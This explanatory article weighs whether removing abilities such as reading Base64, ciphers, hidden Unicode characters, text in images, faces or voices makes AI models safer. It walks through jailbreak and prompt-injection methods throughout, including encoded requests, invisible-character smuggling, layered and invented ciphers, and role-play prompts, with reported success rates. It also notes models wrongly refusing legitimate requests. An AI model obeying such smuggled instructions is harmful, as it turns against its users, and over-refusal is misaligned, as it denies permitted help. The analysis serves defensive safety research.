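# Deliberately withholding perceptual or decoding abilities from AI models as a safety measure

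## How text, images and sound reach a model, and how attackers use them

Withholding an ability from an AI model means deliberately building or deploying it so that it cannot do something it otherwise could. Developers have mostly added abilities to language models, which began as programs that continue a piece of text and can now read street signs and scanned forms and answer speech. A perceptual ability is the ability to extract content from images or sound. A decoding ability is the ability to recover a message from encoded text, such as Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) or a cipher. People rely on both kinds of ability for ordinary work, but attackers also use them to get instructions past a model's safeguards, so a model without them might be safer. Whether it would be depends a good deal on how each kind of input reaches the model.

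### Text

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words or sometimes single characters. Each token comes from a fixed list, and the model looks up a vector for it, a row of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, in which each position can draw on the positions before it. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and the text of any attached document are all part of this one sequence.

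### Images

A vision encoder, a separate network from the language model, turns a photograph into a set of vectors, each summarising part of the picture. A small connecting network called the projector then converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes this design as typical of current models. The converted vectors, or visual tokens, join the text tokens in the same sequence and go through the same layers.

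Many of these encoders follow CLIP, a model that learned from large collections of images paired with text. *MS-Resampler* (2026) identifies the projector as the part that determines what visual information reaches the language model. The language model cannot recover small print that the encoder or projector loses. The open model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, for example, joins an encoder named RICE-ViT to the language model Qwen3 through a small projector. According to *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), the model's developers chose that encoder partly to improve how well the model reads text in images.

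Developers usually add vision to a language model that already works. They freeze the language model and train only the projector, then train the system on instructions about images, as *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The connection between vision and language is imperfect. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models often give different, and frequently worse, answers when they receive the same words as pixels instead of text.

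### Sound

In the older design for handling speech, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text-only language model answers it, and a third program reads the answer aloud. In the newer design, which *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) traces back to early systems such as SpeechGPT, the language model takes in a representation of the sound itself. This design can closely resemble the one for pictures, with an encoder and a projector in front of the language model.

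A transcript discards tone of voice, emphasis and emotion, which direct audio should keep. How much this matters in practice is less clear. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared three open speech models with transcribe-first systems built around the same language models, so that any difference had to come from how they handled sound. One of the three, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its transcribe-first counterpart. When sorting news stories by topic, their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its counterpart. Yet in both models Billa found the words of a transcript emerging in the intermediate layers, and erasing this text information showed that the models needed it. The transcribe-first systems also lost less accuracy in noise. With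 background chatter as loud as the speaker, one lost 2.6 points on judging sentiment, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that takes audio directly, lost 10.2.

So a spoken command may well end up as something close to text even in a model with no separate transcriber.

### Where the skills come from

A model gets most of its skills in pretraining. The developer runs a huge amount of text, much of it raw text from the internet, through the network and adjusts the weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) so that the network predicts the next token better. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the next stages, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. People write ideal answers to a far smaller set of requests, and the model learns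 to imitate those answers. Other people compare answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they would prefer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, regardless of who does it or why.

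Developers don't list the skills a model should learn in pretraining. The network tends to learn whatever helps it predict the next token, and the web contains plenty of Base64, including in web pages and program code. A personal blog post, *LLMs Understand Base64*, gives the likely reason models learn to decode it, which is that knowing what a string contains helps them predict the page around it. The post also suggests that a model trained to follow instructions does so in whatever form they come, much as it answers a question in German without first announcing a translation. This is a guess, but it fits how models behave.

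Ciphers provide a rough test of the idea. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models to decode text in nine schemes and scored the results from 0 to 1 by closeness to the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 0.99 on the Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter along the alphabet) and 0.98 on Morse code, but 0.07 on Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a group of five symbols and is no harder to decode by hand. Length alone cannot explain the gap, because Morse takes 6.9 times as many tokens as plain text and Bacon's cipher 7.9 times. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) attributes the difference to exposure, since Morse code appears often in pretraining text and Bacon's cipher rarely does. The scores are out of date as a measure of what models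 can decode, but the pattern is still informative because it reflects what happens to be on the web rather than anyone's plan for the product.

Safety training covers far fewer kinds of input, because it can only include those that developers thought of. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "mismatched generalization" for the failure of safety training to cover inputs that the model can understand.

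### Attack surface, jailbreak, prompt injection

The attack surface of a system is all the ways an attacker can get input to it and change what it does. For an assistant that sorts a person's email, this includes what the person types and the text of every message that arrives. If the assistant can look at pictures, it also includes every attached photo, which a stranger can send without anyone's permission. Vassilev and colleagues find little support for the idea that a second channel helps a model check the first. They report that overlapping information in text and images does not necessarily make a model harder to fool, and that an attack through one channel can be enough.

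A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. In Wei and colleagues' definition, the model refuses a prompt P, the attacker submits an altered prompt P′, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. In one mild example, P asks which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. Claude v1.3, a model from 2023, refused the question in plain English but answered it when it was encoded in Base64. Wei and colleagues also score a third outcome, neither refusal nor success, for cases such as a model not understanding P′. A model that couldn't read Base64 would fall into this category, which is the simplest argument for withholding such an ability.

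In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party plants instructions in material that the model processes for its user. For example, a recipe page might carry a line telling any AI that summarises it to finish with a joke about onions, so a user who asked only for a summary gets the joke too. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, and use "prompt injection" alone for a wider class that includes users overriding a developer's instructions. They trace the weakness to the single sequence described above, in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, much as older database software could run text that a visitor typed into a form as a command.

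### One instruction by five routes

Suppose a user asks about a museum's opening hours, and the harmless instruction "reply in French" comes with the question. The instruction can arrive in several ways, but in each case it works only if the language model treats the words as an instruction. The table lists what else has to work.

| How "reply in French" arrives | What must work | Is it a separate part? |
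|---|---|---|
| Typed | The tokenizer | Yes, but no text model runs without one |
| Printed on a sign in a photo | The vision encoder and projector | Yes; without them the model takes no pictures at all |
| Typed in Base64 | A decoding skill inside the language model | No |
| Spoken, with a transcript made first | The speech recogniser | Yes |
| Spoken, with audio fed in directly | The audio encoder and its connection to the language model | Usually; without them the model takes no sound |

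The Base64 row is awkward because the model has no separate decoder that a developer could remove. The encoded instruction, UmVwbHkgaW4gRnJlbmNo, enters as ordinary typed characters, and the tokenizer splits it into fragments that look nothing like the tokens for the English words. The model then has to recover the message with the same weights it uses to write French.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) tested six models on simple instructions, such as which language to answer in. Given one instruction alone, all six followed it almost every time, whether it was typed or shown in an image. The experimenters then paired typed instructions with contradictory ones in images, using 21 pairs (French against German was one kind) and 420 queries per model. Every model favoured the typed version, by a factor of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and of 300 for Kimi-K2.6. All six could read the images, so the spread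 must reflect how much weight each gave to the text in them. This preference gives some protection against typographic attacks, in which text is placed in an image to mislead or command a model, but only where a typed instruction contradicts the image, because the models also followed image instructions given alone.

### Who can alter a model

Most people use a model as a hosted service, sending inputs and reading outputs while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Vassilev and colleagues call this query access. Their term for controlling a web page or document that the model will later process is resource control. Neither kind of access lets a person change the weights, so an ability that the developer has removed from them stays removed.

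Some developers also sell fine-tuning. A customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy without access to its weights. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training even when the customer doesn't intend it to. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) collects studies in which a very small number of harmful examples disrupted safety training, and others in which ordinary, harmless data weakened it.

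The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it however they like or attach new parts such as a vision encoder, and no one can recall the copy. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and to trace. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A single training run may be enough for someone with the weights to restore a missing ability that users of a hosted model cannot restore.

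The same update reported that training against attacks was improving, but that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers could keep training models to refuse harmful requests in every form they might take. Alternatively, they could remove a model's ability to take in some of those forms, which would also prevent honest users from using them.

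## What it means to withhold an ability

Suppose a tourist photographs a museum sign that includes the words "reply in French", sends the picture to an assistant with a question in English, and gets an English answer. The sign could have had no effect for any of five reasons, and the assistant's abilities would be very different depending on which one is correct.

The service may have dropped or blurred the picture before the model received it (blocked input). The model may have received the picture but never learned to read print in images. The developer may have removed that skill after the model learned it (unlearning). The model may be able to read the sign but decline to (refusal). Or it may read the sign and report its words to anyone who asks, but treat them as part of the scene rather than as an order from its user (denied authority).

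A developer withholds an ability by intentionally leaving a system unable to perceive or decode something. The developer can block the input, avoid teaching the model the skill, or remove a skill it has learned. A model that refuses to use an ability, or lacks the authority to act on what it reads, still has the ability. Refusal and limits on authority are relevant here mainly as alternatives, since a developer who can get the same safety from one of them has little reason to withhold an ability.

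### Telling the five apart

The simplest test is to ask the model what the sign says. If it doesn't answer, the tester can try other ways to get it to read the sign.

| Form | Response to "What does the sign say?" | What brings the ability out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked input | No correct answer | Giving the model the original picture |
| Never learned | No correct answer | Only as much training as a beginner would need |
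| Removed | No correct answer | Further training, possibly much less than a beginner would need |
| Refusal | The model declines | A reworded request, or a reward for answering |
| Denied authority | The model reads out the words | Nothing, because the ability is already in use |

Prompting is the weakest of these tools, and the only one available to someone limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. It includes rewording a request, giving hints and showing worked examples. A few correct readings show that a model has the ability, but even many failures don't rule it out, because a better prompt might work.

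The tester can go further by using reinforcement learning to reward correct readings without showing the model the right answer. This works only if the model already reads correctly now and then, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Quick improvement therefore suggests that the model already had the ability and something was suppressing it.

Further training on signs paired with their correct readings can teach a model a skill it never had, so success alone is weak evidence that the model already had the skill. The tester also has to measure how quickly the model learns. Suppose it needs *n* examples to reach 90% accuracy, and a similar model that never had the skill needs *m* examples. If *n*/*m* is close to 1, the skill was probably absent, and if it is 0.05, most of the skill probably survived. The comparison model has to match the first in everything except the skill, and developers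 seldom have one. The test also cannot distinguish a perfectly removed ability from one the model never learned. Telling them apart would require the developer's training records.

### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, includes some characters that are invisible on a screen. One block of them contains invisible copies of the basic English letters and punctuation (*Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, on the linguistics blog Language Log, 2024). Many language models can read this text, so a stranger can send an email that looks ordinary to its recipient but contains a hidden command for the AI assistant that summarises it.

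AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* recommends removing hidden Unicode characters before the model receives the text. Its code repeats the removal until the text stops changing, because deleting some characters can join fragments into a new hidden one. This is a small-scale form of blocked input, since the model still receives the rest of the message and its abilities don't change.

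*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested how much skill there is to block. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a wrong answer. With no hints and no tools, the models obeyed in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running code, the rate ranged from 0 to 11%. When Graves also explained the encoding, it reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and character type. Graves treats the results with hints as a measure of what the models can do when prompted, and those without hints as a measure of how readily they fall for the attack unaided.

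That reading is mostly right, but the scoring measures whether a model obeyed the hidden text. A low score could therefore mean that the model couldn't read the text, or that it read the text but didn't accept its authority to give instructions. The hints on how to decode the text were also in the system prompt, so they may have given the hidden instruction some of the developer's authority.

One result shows that it is hard to classify a system from outside. With hints and the code tool, GPT-5.2 obeyed about 70% of the instructions hidden in one family of characters and almost none of those hidden in the other. Graves suspects a difference in tokenizers or training data. Input cleaning that removed the second family would produce the same pattern, because decoding rules can't help a model read characters it never receives.

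Not all developers clean their input. Microsoft had dealt with the problem in Copilot by the time of the Language Log post in October 2024. A year later, the security researcher Viktor Markopoulos found that some form of cleaning protected ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, according to Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini*. Google declined to change Gemini because it considered the attack social engineering, meaning a trick played on a person, and so the user's responsibility, according to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*. This is an odd position, since the user cannot see the text. Despite Google's position, the OECD listed the flaw in its public record of AI incidents as *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025).

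Cleaning also protects software without a language model, such as email filters, which would gain nothing from taking the skill out of an assistant. Kochavi and Wolstencroft at Microsoft found, in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (2026), that spammers now use invisible characters to break up words that email filters search for. The spam campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages in a day, and Microsoft advises normalising the characters before any keyword check, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026).

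### Faces

GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a published account of the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, covers requests to name people in photographs. OpenAI tested the model on pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and employees. It got the model to refuse these requests more than 98% of the time and reduced its accuracy at naming people to 0%.

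A score of 0% suggests that the model declined to choose an answer rather than lacked the ability to recognise people. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as questions with five options, so a model that recognised nobody would still get about 20% by guessing. The card also charts how well the model could match a person to a reference photograph and name prominent people from a single picture, which makes this a clear case of refusal.

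Even if it had not refused, though, GPT-4 might have been unable to name most private individuals in photographs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model recognised people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose picture appeared often in its training data, but not people who rarely appear online. A model can match two photographs of the same stranger without having seen that person in training, and OpenAI had GPT-4 refuse to do that as well.

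Be My Eyes, an app that used GPT-4V to describe blind users' photographs, blocked input for the same reason. Before OpenAI settled on refusals, the app blurred faces and stopped describing people at all, according to The Decoder. Blurring hides expressions as well as identity, so users could not learn whether someone was smiling at them. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of people they met and of their own pictures, and OpenAI began working on a version that would describe faces without naming anyone. This was possible only because the model could still see faces. The GPT-4V system card leaves open whether models should name public figures and whether blind users should get special consideration.

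Developers still differ on whether to let models name people in images. Anthropic tells customers that Claude will refuse to do so. Among models available in 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name a famous couple in a street photograph, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5-VL named both people correctly.

### Voices

GPT-4o, released in 2024, takes in sound directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes further training that taught the model to refuse when a user asks who is speaking and the voice is the only clue. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. The model could still use the words as a clue. It was meant to name Abraham Lincoln if a stranger recited "four score and seven years ago", but to refuse if a celebrity said a random sentence.

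The input isn't blocked, since the recording reaches the model and the model understands it. OpenAI plainly wanted the model to refuse. But these scores measure whether the model refused or complied when it should have, not how often it could match a voice to the right person. The evidence that the model had this ability is therefore weaker than the evidence for faces. To find out whether it did, a tester would have to reward correct identifications and see whether they became more common.

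The model also refused some legitimate requests. The released version handled 83% of the requests it should have answered, up from 70%, and OpenAI warned that it might wrongly refuse to identify a famous quotation.

Another safeguard in the card fits none of the five forms. GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice unintentionally, so OpenAI added a separate program that checks the voice in the output and stops the output if that voice isn't approved. The model keeps the ability and can still use it, but the program blocks the result. Blocking output suits abilities whose harm comes from what the model produces. It helps less when a hidden command makes an assistant delete something, unless the program also checks the assistant's actions.

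### Stunting and the right amount

The idea of making a machine safer by making it less able is older than these products. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two kinds of methods for controlling an AI far more capable than people: motivation selection, which restricts the AI's goals, and capability control. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines capability control as restricting what the AI can do. Bostrom's examples include boxing, which limits the AI's contact with the outside world, and stunting, which limits its faculties or the information it receives.

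Withholding an ability is a narrow kind of stunting, although blocking input also partly resembles boxing. Refusal and denied authority are closer to motivation selection, because the developer leaves the skill intact and trains the model to use it differently.

Bostrom worried that developers would struggle to limit an AI's abilities by the right amount. An AI stunted enough to be safe may be of little use, while a useful one may still be able to improve itself until they lose control of it. Limiting an AI's information has a similar weakness, since a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, adds that capability control may only buy time, because someone else can build an AI without the limits.

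In Bostrom's account, the danger comes from the AI itself. When developers withhold perceptual or decoding abilities, the adversary is usually a person, and the aim is to remove one skill while keeping the model's other abilities. Developers therefore have to decide which skills to remove rather than how much capability to withhold, and consider how well they can remove those skills without weakening others.

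The reading group discussed whether an AI's having many separate abilities would make it easier to limit. One commenter thought so, because developers could set a different limit for each skill, source of information and sense. Another thought targeted changes would be harder. This commenter argued that a sedative reliably slows the whole brain, whereas a stroke destroys some parts and leaves the rest, and that one patient still worked out how to dial a phone within two minutes. A third doubted that anyone could keep an AI from learning programming languages, since understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence. These were guesses, but the last applies quite directly to Base64, which a model decodes with the same weights it uses for everything else.

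### The argument in seven premises

The case for withholding a perceptual or decoding ability rests on these claims:

1. The ability opens a route for attacks that safety training does not cover.
2. Removing the ability stops attackers, who do not simply reroute, or succeed by another method.
3. Developers can separate the ability from what users need.
4. Nothing milder works as well.
5. The ability stays gone.
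6. Its absence does not weaken the defenders.
7. The gain in safety exceeds the cost.

Most of these sound like yes-or-no claims but are matters of degree, and a rough inequality shows how they combine. Let *H* be the harm that attackers would do through the ability over some period, and *r* the share of it that they would do anyway by another route. Let *s* be the share of the remaining protection that lasts, given that the ability may return. Withholding then prevents *s*(1 − *r*)*H*. Against this stand *L*, the value that users lose, and *D*, the extra harm that gets past defenders who no longer have the ability. If the best milder measure prevents harm *M* at a cost *K*, withholding is the better choice when

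*s*(1 − *r*)*H* − *L* − *D* > *M* − *K*.

With the invented values *H* = 100, *r* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.9, withholding prevents 36 units of harm. If users lose 10 and defenders 5, the net gain is 21. A milder measure that prevents 30 units with a loss of 2 is better, with a net gain of 28. But if only 30% of the harm is rerouted, withholding prevents 63 units and is the better choice, with a net gain of 48. The formula leaves out the option of doing both, and nobody has good figures for most of the terms. Still, it shows that the argument can hold despite a weak premise if the others are strong enough, and that the amount of rerouting alone can determine which measure is better.

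Some attackers can get around a withheld ability more easily than others. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can ask a different model, but someone who plants a command in an email has to work with whatever assistant the victim uses. Withholding an ability from that assistant may therefore achieve more, though it does not always achieve much. FireTail (2026), the security firm where Markopoulos works, tried a related trick that hides text behind emoji. It failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant, but worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok. Users determined to identify faces already had better tools than GPT-4. The Decoder pointed to Clearview AI and PimEyes, search systems that were built to identify people from fine details and were far ahead of it.

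The third premise looks strongest for invisible characters, which few people need an assistant to read. But the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales depend on them, and AWS acknowledges that a model may receive plain black flags after cleaning removes those characters. A broader filter would do more damage. Graves warns that removing every zero-width character would break some Indic scripts, and recommends targeting the specific patterns that attackers use. A narrow filter harms fewer users but leaves attackers more routes, which is a small-scale example of Bostrom's problem of amount.

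Whether a milder measure is enough depends on who is trying to get past it. OpenAI's 98% rates for faces and voices came from its own tests, and a rate that is good enough for curious users may not be good enough against someone who can try many times. An advantage of refusal is that the developer can adjust it, as OpenAI did for blind users, without retraining the model to add a missing skill.

A model can also regain an ability without any change to its weights. In Graves's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed 0.8% of hidden instructions across all conditions without the code tool and 49.2% with it. When models did obey with the tool, their answers typically contained a short program for decoding the characters. Erasing the skill from a model might therefore change little if the model can still write and run code. Input cleaning works better against this because it leaves the program nothing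 to decode, but it applies only to text that passes through the developer's service. Someone running an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

Defenders often need the same ability that attackers exploit. OpenAI noted that text-based checks could not find jailbreaks in images, so it used a separate tool to read the text in users' images and had its moderation system score it. For GPT-4o, it did much the same with transcripts of speech. Because the reading tool was separate, the main model could in principle have lost the ability without weakening the check. *D* is larger when a developer relies on the main model to notice an attack and refuse.

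All of this assumes that the first premise holds and *H* is large. The models in Graves's test could often decode hidden text with enough help but almost never acted on it unprompted, so the fact that a model has an ability is poor evidence of how much harm that ability allows. Someone who plants text on a web page usually cannot supply that help, but a user attempting a jailbreak can explain the code along with the encoded request.

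## Whether the ability to decode ciphers makes a model easier to attack

In 2023, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered some harmful requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues measured how often this happened, and later work on cipher attacks still builds on their results. They found that attackers can exploit a model's decoding ability, but also that many other attacks worked without it.

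### Base64 in 2023

Wei and colleagues attribute this to mismatched generalization. The models probably learned to follow Base64 instructions during pretraining, but their safety training is unlikely to have included harmful requests in Base64. Wei and colleagues couldn't check this directly because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so they used the idea to design attacks and tested whether the attacks worked.

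The researchers tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller OpenAI model. The 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Both companies had used such examples to improve their safety training, so this was a hard test for the attacks. The researchers read every answer and labelled it a success for the attacker, a refusal, or unclear. The main Base64 attack used the encoding for both the request and the answer.

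| | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with no attack | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Success with Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Unclear answers with Base64 | 0% | 6% | 91% |
| Success with at least one attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 3% is one request out of 32, the same as with no attack. The model gave unclear answers to 29 of the other 31. It also failed to follow a harmless instruction in Base64, so its inability to read the code protected it, rather than any recognition that the requests were harmful.

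These three models differ in much more than their knowledge of Base64, but Claude v1.3 shows the same pattern on its own. It understood little ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and gave unclear answers to 91% of ROT13 requests. With the same model and safety training, the ROT13 attack succeeded on 3% of requests and the Base64 attack on 38%.

The attack worked best when the model both read and wrote in code. When Wei and colleagues encoded the request but not the answer, the success rate fell to 9% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude. Encoding only the answer gave rates of 6% and 3%. They suggest that the words a model has already written help steer it towards a refusal, and encoding the answer seems to weaken that effect. A developer in 2023 might therefore have gained much of the protection by stopping these models from writing Base64, with no loss to users who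 only wanted to decode text.

### Other ways into the same models

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the clearest example of how attackers can switch to another method when one is blocked. It could not follow Base64, and the complex attacks that included Base64 also failed, but at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests. A role-play prompt that users had shared on a public website worked on 97% of the requests.

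This doesn't show how GPT-4 would have fared if it couldn't decode Base64, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had weaker safety training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often. Settling the question would require removing a model's ability to decode Base64, leaving everything else unchanged, and attacking the model again. Neither Wei and colleagues nor the later studies of cipher attacks described below did this.

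Their results allow a rough estimate of how well attacks would work without Base64. The strongest attacks succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude, and both combined Base64 with other techniques. Among attacks that didn't use Base64, the strongest on GPT-4 was a role-play prompt, at 75%, and the strongest on Claude broke up sensitive words, at 59%. An attacker who used only the best remaining method would have kept about 80% of the success rate on GPT-4 and 70% on Claude. One who could try several methods would probably have kept more.

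This puts *r*, the share of harm that attackers would do anyway, at 0.7 to 0.8 or higher in the previous section's inequality. If the other invented values stay the same, withholding has a net gain of 3 to 12 units, compared with 28 for the milder measure. Success rates on a test are a crude proxy for harm, but the estimate is at least based on real attacks.

Attackers' ability to switch methods also limits what developers can achieve by training against particular attacks. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. None of the popular role-play prompts worked on it, and it even refused a harmless role-play request. But for every harmful request tested, at least one other attack succeeded.

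### Invented ciphers

Developers have had three years to add Base64 to their safety training, and many probably have. Attackers can switch to ciphers that the training doesn't cover. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues tested this with well-known ciphers and new ones of their own. They built a benchmark called CipherBench to measure how accurately models decode harmless text, then measured how often the models answered harmful requests written in the same ciphers.

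Their results for four older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1) cover nine ways of disguising text, which gives 36 pairs of model and disguise. In 13 pairs, the model decoded at least 70% of the messages correctly, and the attacks succeeded 43% of the time on average. In 22 pairs, it decoded at most 14%, and the attacks succeeded 21% of the time on average. The attacks therefore succeeded about twice as often when the model could usually decode the messages, but a model that usually could not was still far from safe.

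This seems to happen because a model can answer a request without decoding all of it. Handa and colleagues found that smaller models often recovered enough words to work out what the user wanted. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four, correctly decoded only 6% of messages in which numbers and symbols stood in for letters, yet it gave harmful answers to 72% of the requests in that form. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* warns that even partial comprehension can expose a model to attack. To get the full benefit of withholding, a developer would have to remove partial comprehension as well as accurate decoding.

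GPT-4o decoded Base64 every time and an invented word-substitution cipher 98% of the time, yet the Base64 attack succeeded on 10% of harmful requests and the invented cipher on 40%. Handa and colleagues think that newer models' safety training probably includes common ciphers, which would explain the difference. On another set of harmful requests, however, the rates were 51% and 77%. Training may have helped with Base64, but the attack's success rate depends heavily on what the attackers asked for.

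Layering one cipher on another raised the highest attack success rate from 60% to 72% on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, and from 40% to 78% on GPT-4o. Weaker models could hardly decode the layered messages, so the extra layer gave attackers no clear benefit against them.

Without ciphers, these attackers might not have succeeded so easily against GPT-4o. Handa and colleagues tried the same requests with two attacks in ordinary language, which succeeded 0% and 2% of the time. On Llama 3.1 8B, an automated attack in ordinary language succeeded 90% of the time, slightly more than the best single cipher at 88%.

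For gpt-oss-20b, the comparison has to come from a different experiment. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a 71.4% success rate for a combination of several well-known techniques, none of them a cipher. That is almost the same as the 72% for layered ciphers, but the match is partly luck, because the two groups used different requests and judged the answers differently. The newer experiment also used only 70 requests, in seven categories, and 71.4% corresponds to success in five of the seven. Still, an attacker who could no longer use ciphers on this model would have had a good alternative. The paper also lists typical success rates for single techniques, including 5–15% for encodings such as Base64 and above 70% for attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

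These results suggest that withholding decoding ability helps most when a model's other defences are already good. If ordinary role play still works, attackers have little need for a cipher, so removing the ability to read one changes little. GPT-4o resisted the two attacks in ordinary language but not the ciphers, so its decoding ability may have been one of its weaker points. Two ordinary-language attacks are too few to be sure, especially since attacks over several turns work so well elsewhere.

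All of these experiments concern jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the attacker would usually have fewer ways to reroute.

### Codes taught during a conversation

A developer could make a list of known ciphers and try to remove each of them from the model, or train the model to refuse all of them. The trouble is that anyone can invent another. Consider only the codes that replace each letter of the alphabet with a different letter or leave it as it is. There are 26 choices for the first letter, 25 for the second and so on, which gives

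26! = 26 × 25 × … × 1 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶

possible alphabets. At a billion a second, a developer would need about 13 billion years to go through them. And this leaves out codes that replace whole words, rearrange the text or combine several steps.

A model can recognise a type of code without having seen every code of that type, so this large number doesn't make the task hopeless, but it does mean that a developer can't work through a list of every code. Maskey and colleagues concluded from tests of models from 2024 that models can read only the ciphers that appeared in their pretraining data. If that were true, a developer could concentrate on the few dozen schemes that are common on the web.

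But a user can also explain a code. If someone tells an assistant that "zib" means Tuesday and "mot" means library, then asks whether the mot is open on zib, the assistant can answer without having seen either word before, because language models can pick up a new rule from an explanation or a few examples in the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

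Bijection learning applies the same ability to ciphers. Huang, Li and Tang introduced the method in 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. A bijection is a one-to-one matching, here between ordinary characters and random substitutes, which the model learns during the conversation. According to Maskey and colleagues, attackers can adjust the difficulty of the code, and there are too many possible codes for any fixed filter to cover. They report success rates of up to 88% on GPT models for this attack and a related one that uses program code.

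Newer models learn such codes better. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) found that recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could converse in a made-up letter code, and that doing so weakened their refusals. Older or smaller models produced mostly gibberish. Each success rate was calculated from only five samples. As with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64, the weaker models were safe from this attack because they couldn't use the code.

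The ability at issue has become much broader, though. A developer might conceivably remove a model's ability to decode Base64 and leave its other skills mostly intact. But to prevent the model from learning new codes, the developer would have to weaken its ability to learn a rule from an explanation. People depend on that ability when they give a model a company's abbreviations, the notation of a mathematics paper or the rules of a new game. The third premise, that developers can separate decoding from what users need, looks plausible for Base64 but much less so for codes in general.

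Blocking strange-looking input is no easier. Maskey and colleagues tested a filter that removes the most improbable parts of a text. The filter cut the share of harmless Caesar-cipher messages that GPT-4o decoded exactly from 90% to 10%. With the same filter, GPT-4o still exactly decoded 90% of harmless Morse code messages, slightly more than without it, and 86% of harmful ones. Honest users could therefore no longer rely on the Caesar cipher, while attackers could still use Morse code.

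### Safety training as the alternative

If nobody can list every code, safety training has to work on codes the model has never seen. Wei and colleagues called for safety-capability parity, the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They expected the problem to get worse with larger models unless safety training also broadened. They suggested that GPT-5 might learn to follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably.

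GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at ciphers, and also much safer. In Handa and colleagues' tests, attacks using a single cipher never succeeded against it, and attacks using layered ciphers succeeded at most 8% of the time. The reported rates move in steps of two percentage points, which suggests 50 requests per test, so 8% would be four harmful answers. GPT-5 decoded between 72% and 82% of the layered messages, so inability to read them can't explain the low success rates. It also correctly answered harmless requests in cipher, so it wasn't refusing everything that looked strange.

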